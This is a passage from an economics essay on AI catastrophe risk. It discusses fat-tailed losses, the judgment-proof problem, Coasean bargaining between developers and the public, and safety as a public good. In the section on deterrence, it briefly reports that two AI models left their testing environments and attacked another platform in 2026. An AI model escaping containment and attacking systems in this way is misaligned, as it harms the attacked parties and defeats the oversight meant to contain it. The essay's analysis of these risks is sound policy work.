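| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 2% | 21% |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 0.05% | 5% |

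If α is 2, a trillion-dollar developer could pay for nearly all of its expected harm, so the judgment-proof problem hardly matters for it. If α is 1.1, nearly half of the expected harm would exceed what it could pay.

Many estimates of this exponent for disasters are below 1. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, studied 72 epidemics and pandemics over about 2,500 years and found an exponent well below 1 for deaths. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, found an exponent equivalent to about 0.5 for battle deaths in wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an exponent of about 0.7 for personal records lost in a data breach.

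If the exponent α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite unless the size of a disaster is limited. Real disasters always have a limit, since a pandemic, for example, cannot kill more than the whole population. If α is 0.7 and no accident can cost more than $100 trillion, a little less than a year's world output, then 77% of the expected loss is above $1 trillion.

These estimates should not be applied directly to AI. They count deaths and records, not dollars, and a handful of extreme events largely determines each one. Nobody has the data to estimate an exponent for AI accidents, and even a good record of smaller accidents would not be enough. If α were 1.1, a record of 1,000 accidents of at least $1 billion each would probably include none above $1 trillion, although accidents of that size would account for half of the expected loss.

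### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman considered how much people should give up today to secure one extra unit of consumption in an uncertain future. He found that with fat tails, and under some standard assumptions, there is no limit. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Economists commonly value an extra unit of future consumption at C^(−γ), where C is future consumption as a multiple of today's and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is now. If consumption falls to a hundredth, the unit is worth 10,000 times as much.

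The average also depends on the probability of each outcome. If the growth of consumption follows a bell curve and people know how wide the curve is, the probability of a fall shrinks so quickly with its size that extreme falls add little to the average, which is finite. But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of past observations, and it may be larger than they think. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student t distribution, whose tails are much fatter.

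The last step multiplies the two together. The probabilities below are illustrative and relative to the chance of a fall to a tenth.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Relative probability, thin tail | Value × probability, thin tail | Relative probability, fat tail | Value × probability, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1/1,000 | 10 | 1/8 | 1,250 |
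| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1/100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1/27 | 37,000 |

With the thin tail, each row adds less than the one above it and the total approaches a finite limit, while with the fat tail each row adds more and the total grows without limit. More observations make the tail thinner, but the total remains infinite after any finite number of them.

Taken literally, the result means that people today should give up almost everything for the slightest improvement in the worst futures. Weitzman did not recommend that. He made the answer finite by limiting how bad the future could get, based on the value of a statistical life. But the answer then depended heavily on the limit, which economists know very little about.

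Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay any amount to remove even a minute chance of zero consumption, and nobody behaves that way. Nordhaus also objected that societies can learn as a danger develops and change course before the worst happens. This objection may be weaker for AI than for the climate, if an AI catastrophe could come quickly.

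Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that fat tails matter less than Weitzman suggested. If the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, depending on the other assumptions. Pindyck also pointed out that climate change is one of several possible catastrophes, along with pandemics and nuclear terrorism, and that a society cannot give up most of its income to prevent each of them.

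These criticisms seem right, and they rule out using the theorem to claim that AI safety is worth any price. The theorem also fits extinction badly, because it concerns the value of extra consumption in a terrible future, and after extinction nobody would be left to consume. The case for preventing extinction relies instead on the value of the lives lost, which is finite in estimates such as Jones's.

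The theorem shows that society's calculation can depend heavily on how bad the worst outcomes are. But a developer worth $1 trillion can ignore uncertainty about whether losses would reach $2 trillion or $200 trillion, because its owners would lose $1 trillion either way.

### Evidence from hazardous industries

Economists have looked for the judgment-proof problem in industries where companies can harm workers or the environment and then go bankrupt. One early study examined hazards that take years to show up, such as exposure to a substance that later causes disease. The delay gives a company time to arrange its affairs before anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that large companies avoid future damages by handing dangerous tasks to small companies with few assets. They tested this with a regression analysis of new small companies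 in the United States between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed. They link the new rules to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky industries. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the number of companies, not how safely they worked.

Akey and Appel studied whether pollution changed when parent companies gained protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. Before 1998, some American appeals courts made a parent pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site if it had been able to control the subsidiary, while others required more direct involvement. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled in United States v. Bestfoods that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting facility. The ruling protected parents in regions where the ability to control a subsidiary had been enough, and changed little elsewhere. Akey and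 Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling, using data on 6,953 parent companies.

Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output did not change measurably, so the extra pollution seems to have come from taking less care. The effects were concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter. They were also stronger where executives' pay rewarded volatility, as the option theory predicts.

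The Texas oil industry provides a test in the other direction. Operators are supposed to plug oil wells that stop producing so that the wells do not leak, but some went bankrupt instead, leaving what the industry calls orphan wells. In 2001 Texas passed a law that required operators to post bonds or buy insurance against such costs, which made it harder to escape the costs through bankruptcy. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies the law's effects.

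The rule took effect for each operator when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when to comply. Boomhower found that the share of operators leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in that year, from a base of about 10%. Most of those that left were small. In a separate estimate, 28% of the smallest fifth left that year, compared with 7% of the largest fifth.

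Departing operators left about 3 orphan wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by about 69%, or by 51% when compared with neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such reform. The blowout figures are less direct evidence than the others because they cover the whole state, as Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators.

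Violations fell among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, which could already pay for the damage they did, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). This pattern fits the theory well. Part of the improvement came from the small drillers with the worst records shutting down and larger ones taking over much of their production.

Large companies can also transfer their liabilities to smaller ones. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American oil and gas wells with low revenue are especially likely to go to companies with low revenue. The wells produce about as much after the transfer, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 per well, and the United States has about 2.1 million unplugged abandoned wells, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers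 and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*.

These findings are good evidence that companies take less care when someone else will pay for the harm. Applying them to AI requires a large extrapolation, because four-fifths of the Texas operators took in roughly $1 million a year or less, and none of the studies looked at a company that could cause damage worth 20 times its own value. The evidence on subsidiaries and transfers may apply more readily. When a much larger technology company owns an AI developer, the parent has more assets to lose, but only as long as the courts can reach them.

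### Whether losing a trillion dollars is deterrent enough

The owners of a trillion-dollar developer have far more at stake than the owners of a small oil company. One could reasonably think that they wouldn't risk so much to save a few billion dollars on safety.

The largest AI developers could pay for the damage from many accidents. CSIS, a Washington research institute, warns in *Who Pays?* that hackers need only one effective method of attack to cause billions of dollars in damage. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay for such an attack a hundred times over, so the judgment-proof problem would barely arise. The more pressing question would be whether the developer was liable at all. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), the law was unclear on who was responsible after two AI models left their testing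 environments and attacked another platform in 2026.

The threat of losing $1 trillion can also give a developer enough reason to reduce the risk of larger catastrophes, depending on what safety costs. In the example, the developer spends $3.5 billion to halve the risk. If a single measure would remove the whole 1% risk, the developer would pay up to $10 billion for it, which is 1% of $1 trillion. It would buy the measure for $8 billion, and the judgment-proof problem would disappear, but it would refuse to pay $12 billion, even though the measure would save society $200 billion in expected harm.

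Cheaper safety also narrows the gap when the developer can choose how much to spend. If every precaution in the example cost a tenth as much, the developer would spend $1.5 billion and leave a risk of 0.05%, while society would prefer spending of $3 billion and a risk of 0.0025%. The developer would still accept 20 times as much risk as society would prefer, but its choice would cost society $8 billion instead of $80 billion. The argument that the private deterrent is enough therefore depends on safety being cheap or the largest catastrophes being very unlikely.

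They also depend on the developer staying valuable. In the example, a start-up worth $10 billion that could cause the same catastrophe would spend nothing on safety. A developer that had fallen behind its rivals and lost most of its value would have less to lose from an accident just when it most needed a success.

Extinction would also kill the developer's managers and staff, so they have more than money at stake. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, the deaths of 10,000 employees would add $100 billion to the private loss. If the developer counted their lives in full, its safety spending would rise from about $3.5 billion to $3.9 billion.

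## Why private bargaining does not settle the matter

In the example of the $1 trillion developer, the potential victims have good reason to pay for more safety. On its own, the developer spends $3.5 billion and accepts a 0.5% risk. Raising its spending to $18.4 billion would cost its owners about $10 billion, after allowing for the lower risk to their shares, and would save everyone else about $90 billion in expected losses. Any payment between those two sums would make both sides better off. The $10 billion would be about $1.30 for each of the world's 8 billion people, in return for protection worth about $11 each.

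If people always struck such deals, the gap between private and social loss would close without a tax or regulation. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase explained when this would happen.

### The rancher and the farmer

Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three destroy 6 tons, and crops sell for $1 a ton, so the third steer adds $3 of damage. Suppose it would earn the rancher $2 (Coase leaves this figure open). If the rancher must pay for damage, keeping the third steer would lose him $1, so he does without it. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed and the rancher will accept anything above $2, so it still goes. If it earned $4 instead, the rancher would keep it under either rule, so the law affects who pays whom but not the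 size of the herd.

The same reasoning applies to the developer. If people had a right to compensation for the risk, the developer would count their expected loss along with its own and spend $18.4 billion. It would then pay them about 60 cents each for the remaining risk, instead of receiving at least $1.30 from each.

Coase used the example to criticise Pigou's habit of asking only how to restrain the party that causes the harm. Protecting the farmer harms the rancher, and sometimes the farmer can avoid the damage more cheaply. If a field earns the farmer $2 and the cattle would do $3 of damage, the best deal is for the rancher to pay the farmer to leave it unplanted. Potential victims of AI accidents may also be able to provide some protection more cheaply. For example, a hospital could keep a way of working without AI.

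Later economists called this result the Coase theorem. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) states that if people are rational and making deals costs nothing, they will use resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights at the start. The outcome will be the same under every allocation of rights only if further conditions hold, including that wealth does not limit what people can offer. That condition fails when lives are at stake. A poor person can pay very little to avoid a risk of death, but might refuse a large sum to accept one.

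Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it, and these costs are often high enough to prevent a deal. He suggested direct government regulation as an alternative for smoke that affects a vast number of people. So Coase's article gives little support for leaving AI catastrophe to private bargaining.

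Coase's logic works well in small groups. *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) describes a 1982 experiment in which Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer had groups of two or three people bargain over real payments. When one person controlled the outcome and everybody knew the payoffs, 89.5% of 114 decisions were efficient. The rate was substantially lower when people had limited information or shared control.

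### What a bargain over catastrophe would need

Before anyone can sell a right, the law has to settle who owns it. Deryugina and colleagues find that disagreement over ownership is a major reason pollution disputes end up in court. Companies do pay when the law is clear enough. In 2002, American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, where people were worried about fly ash from its power plant. The town's lawyers had threatened to sue, and the law of nuisance made the threat credible. It is much less clear that anyone could sue over a small chance of a future AI catastrophe. Moving away, as Cheshire's residents could, would not protect anyone from a global disaster.

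Private bargaining gets harder as the number of parties grows. Deryugina and colleagues cite research by Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins on companies that drew oil from the same field, where each had reason to pump too fast. Groups of four or five companies could agree on limits. Groups of 10 to 12 could agree only to ask the state to intervene, and larger groups could not agree on anything. A bargain that covered the whole social loss from an AI catastrophe would need billions of parties.

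The developer and the public would also need to roughly agree on the danger. The rancher and the farmer can both count the ruined crops, but nobody can measure the risk from an AI system that way. Suppose the developer believes the starting risk is 1%, while the public believes it is 0.01%. The public would then value the extra safety at about $0.9 billion instead of $90 billion, far less than the developer would want for it.

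Bargaining also gives the developer reason to mislead. A developer gains by exaggerating the danger if the public pays it to be safe, and by understating the danger if it must pay for imposing a risk. Coase saw that the rancher might similarly enlarge the herd just to extract a bigger payment. He thought this would not affect the herd's final size, but an AI catastrophe could happen while the parties were still manoeuvring.

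If people had a right not to be exposed, a developer would have to buy their consent, and it probably couldn't afford to. On Jones's figures, Americans alone would want $34 trillion to accept a 1% risk of extinction. It might be good for such a deal to fail, because some systems are not worth the risk. But a developer that keeps only a few per cent of the benefits could also fail to buy consent for a system that would make nearly everyone better off.

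Damages for breach of contract would do little to deter a developer that could not pay them after a catastrophe. A contract to prevent a catastrophe would therefore have to cover the developer's conduct beforehand, such as its safety spending, and allow somebody to inspect it. Even ordinary pollution deals can fail because they are hard to enforce. Finland spent a decade trying to reduce sulphur pollution from mines and smelters across the Russian border, with support from Norway and Sweden. Deryugina and colleagues attribute the effort's failure partly to the difficulty of writing and enforcing contracts in Russia.

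People not yet born cannot take part in the bargaining. If a catastrophe in the example would cost them as much as it would cost everyone alive, people who bargained only for themselves would leave twice as much risk as they should. A trustee could speak for future people but would have none of their money to offer. Governments can in effect charge future people by borrowing, which private bargainers cannot do.

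### Why free negotiation can still fail

Most of these obstacles make a deal more costly or harder to enforce. Economists have also found reasons why large groups fail to agree even when bargaining costs nothing.

One reason is that people can hide how much they value something. Suppose two neighbours are considering a flood barrier that costs $20. Each values it at either $20 or $6, with equal probability, and only that person knows which. They agree that if both say $20, each pays $10. If one says $20 and the other says $6, the first pays $14 and the second pays $6. If both say $6, they don't build it.

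A neighbour who values the barrier at $20 might be tempted to say $6. The lie saves $4 if the other neighbour says $20. But if the other says $6, the one who lied loses the barrier and the $6 they would have gained from it. The two cases are equally likely, so the neighbour does better on average by telling the truth.

Now suppose that a million people are considering a barrier that costs $10 million. Their average valuation is about $13, so everyone knows that the barrier is worth building. But a single person's lie no longer affects whether it is built, so everyone who values it at $20 claims to value it at $6. If nobody has to pay more than they claim the barrier is worth, the group collects only $6 million and the barrier is not built.

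Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved a general version of this result. They assumed that everybody must agree and that one person's valuation carries no information about another's. Under very mild further conditions, the probability that a group approves a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows.

How much a person would pay to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on their beliefs about AI and their concern for the future, which a negotiator cannot observe. The theorem may still overstate the difficulty of bargaining here, because new evidence about AI would change many people's valuations together, and a negotiator could then partly check one person's claim against what others say. The theorem's result also depends heavily on the requirement that everybody agree. *Property Rights and Efficiency of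 Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) shows that whether bargaining succeeds depends on who holds which rights, and that some arrangements reach the efficient outcome only by slightly coercing people into taking part.

People can also stay away from the negotiations. Suppose six households could buy a street lamp for $10, and it is worth $4 to each of them. Those who come to a meeting will bargain sensibly and split the cost, but the lamp will light the whole street. If exactly three households attend, each pays $3.33 and gains 67 cents. None of them would gain by leaving, because the lamp is worth only $8 to the remaining two, who would not buy it. The three households that stay at home gain $4 each, so every household would prefer to stay at home while three others attend.

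If the households cannot agree in advance on who will attend, each may decide at random. Attending and staying at home pay equally well, on average, when each household attends about 20% of the time. The street then gets its lamp only about 9% of the time, although the lamp is worth a combined $24 to the households.

In *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997), Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson built a model in which people first decide whether to take part, and those who do then bargain without friction. The outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient outcome.

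The developer example shows why small costs matter so much in a large group. If the choice is between the whole $18.4 billion programme and none of the extra safety, about 900 million people would have to take part before the deal was worth making. If exactly that many did, each would gain at most about a millionth of a cent, which is less than the value of the time needed to read the invitation. Everyone else would be free-riding, which means benefiting from the extra safety while leaving others to pay for it.

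Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, tested the model in an experiment and found that the outcome did fall short of full efficiency. Some later theory suggests that everyone may have reason to join at the start if, for example, talks can reopen whenever somebody stays out. But people usually have to spend money before talks begin, for instance on lawyers or understanding the risk. *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001) examines such costs. A party that expects to get little from the deal may refuse to pay them, and a separate negotiation over who should pay would bring preliminary costs of its own.

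Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that restores efficiency. Baliga and Maskin (2003), in *Mechanism Design for the Environment*, likewise argue that when nobody can be excluded from the benefits of cleaner air, an efficient outcome requires making people take part. The same would apply to a lower risk of extinction.

### Representatives and AI agents

When a problem affects many people, one party can bargain for all of them. Deryugina and colleagues find that most of the substantial deals in their survey involved a government or an environmental group acting for a large population. In Santa Maria, California, the city council taxed people who lived near a foul-smelling feedlot and used the money to pay the owner to close it.

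Countries have done the same for their citizens. In 1972, a French state-owned potash company was dumping salt in the Rhine, which damaged farming and drinking water in the Netherlands. Four governments agreed to compensate the company for reducing the pollution. The Netherlands, downstream, paid 34% of the cost, France paid 30%, and Germany and Switzerland paid the rest. The negotiations were so difficult that the Dutch recalled their ambassador, but the deal held long enough for the four countries to revise it in 1991.

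These cases are a good answer to the claim that bargaining can never work for millions of people. They also suggest that governments could bargain with each other over AI, since no higher authority can tax or regulate them all. But they offer less support for private bargaining. Santa Maria solved the problem by taxing people, whether or not they would have paid voluntarily. Environmental groups rely on donations, so they raise only what people choose to give. Deryugina and colleagues caution that such deals make the parties better off but are not necessarily efficient.

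AI itself might make bargaining easier. Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines AI agents that know what their users want and negotiate for them over harms now too small or scattered to be worth discussing. Peyman Shahidi and co-authors are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They expect agents to cut the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also to create new problems, such as congestion.

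AI agents could plausibly help neighbours bargain over noise, or help thousands of residents bargain with a factory. They would help less with failures that occur even when communication is easy. An agent that serves its user faithfully would understate the user's valuation or stay out of the deal whenever that saved the user money. Users could tell their agents to pay $1.30 only if everyone else does, which removes the temptation to free-ride but lets a single refusal block the deal. The public's agents might also run on systems built by the developer they were bargaining with.

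### Developers bargaining with one another

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, about as many as the oil companies that managed to agree. A bargain between them could achieve a lot. Suppose that five developers are worth $1 trillion each and that a catastrophe caused by any one of them would wipe out all five. Together they could lose $5 trillion, so they would want the developer in the example to spend $11.5 billion on safety instead of $3.5 billion. The extra spending would cut the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.1%. On this curve, it would achieve about 90% of the gain society could get from the best level of spending, although the risk would still be four times as high as society would choose.

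This result assumes that the developers can trust each other to keep the deal. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model of jobs to explain why that may be difficult. A company that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings, but the laid-off workers' lost spending hurts every company in the market. With five equal companies, each bears only a fifth of the loss it causes. Each therefore does best by automating too much, whatever the others do, so no voluntary agreement is self-enforcing. The same could happen with catastrophe, if a developer kept all the profit from moving faster and shared the danger with its rivals.

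In late July 2026, employees of AI companies added to the pressure for a slowdown with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees can embarrass their employers or resign, but they can't sign an agreement on the companies' behalf. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported fears in the industry and in government that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead.

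On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed slowing AI progress until safety work could keep up. He wanted independent evaluators inside every leading developer, then an agreement between developers in democratic countries on how fast to advance, and finally coordination with China. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. But neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI had accepted a limit on speed. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Altman committed only to the evaluators and Musk wrote only "Dario is right".

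Such a limit might also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, because companies that agree to produce less can charge more. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. A law that protects some joint research offers only partial cover. Amodei therefore asked the government for an antitrust waiver. A writer in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

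Critics saw the proposal as a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes it as a classic way of raising rivals' costs, since Anthropic would accept a burden and ask governments to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that only large, established companies could afford to comply. Slowing down may still be a good idea even if these critics are right about Anthropic's interests. They do identify a real weakness in bargains between developers, which is that the public is absent from the negotiations. Developers could therefore agree on too little safety, or use safety as a reason to limit competition and raise prices.

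Checking compliance would be difficult too. Amodei's model for a speed limit was SALT, the Cold War talks on limiting American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside the companies might solve part of this problem, but the companies would have to let them in.

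The White House accord of 29 September came closer to a signed deal. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed on four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. The companies also agreed to meet to set safety standards.

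None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance or how much risk it may take. Trump said the accord had moral force but nobody could enforce it in court, according to InfoCity's *Дональд Трамп и главы IT-гигантов США подписали соглашение о контроле над ИИ* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The American public gained no right it could enforce, even if one counts the president as its representative, much as the Dutch government represented people along the Rhine. People in other countries had no representative in the negotiations.

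On 30 November, Amodei followed his first essay with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI systems to build more capable ones). In a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he added that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is some evidence that a developer will slow down without a deal, although outsiders cannot easily tell what it cost.

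Amodei's turn to legislation was consistent with what he had written in September, that regulation was the most effective way to slow development because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The groups of 10 to 12 oil companies had similarly been unable to agree on limits themselves but able to agree that the state should intervene.

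## Risk reduction as a public good

Deals over AI safety are hard to strike partly because the parties would be paying for a lower chance of catastrophe, which is a public good. Public goods are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that the supplier cannot stop anyone from benefiting.

A sandwich is both rival and excludable. A film on a streaming service is non-rival, because a million people can watch it at once, but the company can exclude anyone who doesn't subscribe. Fish in the open sea are rival but non-excludable, since every fish one boat catches is lost to the rest, and nobody can keep other boats away.

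If safety spending cuts the risk of a global catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, each of the world's 8 billion people gets the whole half-point reduction, and a child born tomorrow gets it without reducing anyone else's protection. A developer couldn't sell this protection only to subscribers, because people who paid nothing would be protected too.

Some safety work also makes a product easier to sell, but the theory of public goods applies to work that mainly makes the world safer.

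### Adding up everyone's benefit

People who buy sandwiches can each choose how many they want. Everyone gets the same amount of a public good, so the benefit of one more unit is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. The economist Paul Samuelson gave the resulting rule in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). Society should provide the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost:

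MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

In the $1 trillion developer example, the best level of safety spending is $18.4 billion, which meets this condition. The last dollar removes 5 cents of expected loss for the developer's owners and 95 cents for everyone else.

Now suppose there are four developers, each worth $1 trillion. A catastrophe caused by any of them would wipe out all four, and would still cost society $20 trillion in total. Their safety spending adds up to X billion dollars, and the risk is 1% × e^(−X/5). One more dollar of safety spending, whoever pays it, reduces expected losses by 2 × e^(−X/5) dollars for each developer, 8 × e^(−X/5) for the four together and 40 × e^(−X/5) for society. Setting each reduction equal to one dollar gives three different values of X.

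| Who chooses | Total safety spending ($ billion) | Remaining risk | Spending plus expected social loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer separately | 5 × ln 2 ≈ 3.5 | 0.5% | 103.5 |
| The four developers together | 5 × ln 8 ≈ 10.4 | 0.125% | 35.4 |
| Society | 5 × ln 40 ≈ 18.4 | 0.025% | 23.4 |

The $3.5 billion is the four developers' combined spending. A single developer would spend the same amount, so adding three more companies with just as much to lose doesn't increase the total. Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper on computer security, shows that this is true for any number of identical parties whose efforts add up. As more of them join, their total effort stays the same, while the optimal total rises.

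If one of the four were worth $2 trillion, it would want total spending of $6.9 billion and would pay for all of it. At that level, another dollar of spending would be worth only 50 cents to each of the others, so they would spend nothing.

Outside money can also displace developers' own spending. If a government paid for $2 billion of the same safety work, the four original developers would cut their spending from $3.5 billion to $1.5 billion. The total would rise only if the government spent more than $3.5 billion.

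The developers would gain from an agreement. Acting separately, each spends about $0.9 billion and has an expected loss of $5 billion. Under a deal to spend $10.4 billion in equal shares, each would spend $2.6 billion and have an expected loss of $1.25 billion, leaving each about $2 billion better off. But a developer that dropped out while the other three kept paying would save $2.6 billion and raise its expected loss by only about $0.85 billion.

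Even if the four developers kept to a deal, it would close less than half of the spending gap, because they would still count only $4 trillion of the $20 trillion loss. The remaining risk would be five times what society would choose.

### When efforts do not simply add up

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good may depend on the sum of people's contributions, on the smallest contribution, or on the largest. He called the last two cases weakest link and best shot. Varian illustrates all three with a city's defences, where safety may depend on the builders' total work on a wall, on the height of its lowest point, or on the height of the tallest of several walls.

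The economist Scott Barrett applied a similar classification to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Climate change is a total-effort problem, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because as long as the virus circulated in one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one successful mission would save everyone.

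AI safety measures fit these cases only loosely. Searching for flaws in widely used open-source software is a total-effort case, because every flaw someone fixes helps. Each developer's work to prevent accidents with its own systems is similar. If four developers each create a risk of 0.25%, one of them can lower the total from 1% to 0.875% by halving its own share, even if the others change nothing.

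Security against theft is closer to a weakest-link good. If several developers have models that could help someone make a biological weapon, a thief will target the developer with the poorest security. Likewise, a person who wants such help from a chatbot will look for the one that refuses least. A research breakthrough, such as a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its developers, fits the best-shot case if rivals can copy it.

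The four-developer example gives different answers depending on whether the sum, the lowest or the highest of the four spending levels determines the risk. In all three cases, the risk falls along the same curve as before.

| Case | Developers acting separately ($ billion) | Developers acting together ($ billion) | Best for society ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 3.5 in total | 10.4 in total | 18.4 in total |
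| Weakest link | Up to 3.5 each | 3.5 each | 11.5 each |
| Best shot | 3.5 by one developer | 10.4 by one developer | 18.4 by one developer |

In the weakest-link case, no developer can free-ride, because spending less lowers everyone's protection, including its own. Four identical developers acting separately can therefore reach the spending level they would choose together, as Varian also finds. But people outside the companies bear $16 trillion of the loss, so the socially optimal spending per developer is more than three times as high.

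The developers may not even reach $3.5 billion each. If three of them spend nothing, the fourth gains nothing by spending, so any common level between zero and $3.5 billion can persist. To reach $3.5 billion, each developer needs to trust that the others will spend as much. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that if the parties do not know one another's costs, even the best outcome they can reach by acting separately is inefficient.

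A developer with little to lose can also keep the risk high for everyone. If one of the four were a start-up worth $10 billion, it would spend nothing and the risk would stay at 1%. The other three would gain by paying for about $2 billion of safety at the start-up and matching that spending at their own companies. The final campaign against smallpox cost about $300 million, and foreign donors similarly paid roughly a third of it. Money is not always enough. In 2003, states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination because of rumours about the vaccine, and the virus spread to countries that had been free of it.

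In the best-shot case, three of the four developers spend nothing, and anything they spent would be wasted. The shortfall arises because the fourth stops at $3.5 billion. Free-riding does little harm if the party that acts has enough at stake. The United States, for example, would have good reason to deflect an asteroid even if nobody else contributed.

Experiments support these distinctions. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, note that people free-ride much less than the usual theory predicts. They suggest this is partly because the amount of a public good is not always the sum of contributions. Their experiments with summation, weakest-link and best-shot games strongly confirmed that free-riding is least common under weakest link and most common under best shot. Companies with billions of dollars at stake may behave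 differently from the participants.

The remedies also differ across the three cases. If risk reduction depends on total effort, more money from anyone helps, as long as it does not merely replace what developers would have spent. A weakest-link problem requires a minimum standard, inspections and help for whoever is furthest behind. In a best-shot problem, a government could pay one capable team to do the work and publish the results, though it may be worth funding several teams if nobody knows which approach will succeed.

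Varian concludes that under total effort, the party that can prevent a failure most cheaply should pay a fine equal to everyone else's losses. Under weakest link, making one party compensate the others would backfire, because those who expected compensation would have no reason to take precautions themselves. A negligence rule works better because it makes everyone who falls below the required level of care liable and gives the parties a common level to aim for. Neither rule deters much if the developer cannot pay, which makes inspection before an accident more important.

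### Why governments also spend too little

Governments seem well placed to provide public goods because they can tax people and set standards. But protection from a global catastrophe benefits every country, while the government that provides it pays from its own budget. Leigh argues in his lecture that each government therefore has reason to hope others will pay for safer laboratories or stronger AI safeguards.

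The temptation is greater for small countries. Suppose the losses in the example fall on countries in proportion to the size of their economies. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, would lose $5 trillion and would want $11.5 billion of safety spending even if it paid for all of it. Australia, with less than 2%, would lose under $400 billion. Even the first dollar of safety spending would reduce Australia's expected losses by less than a dollar, so it would spend nothing.

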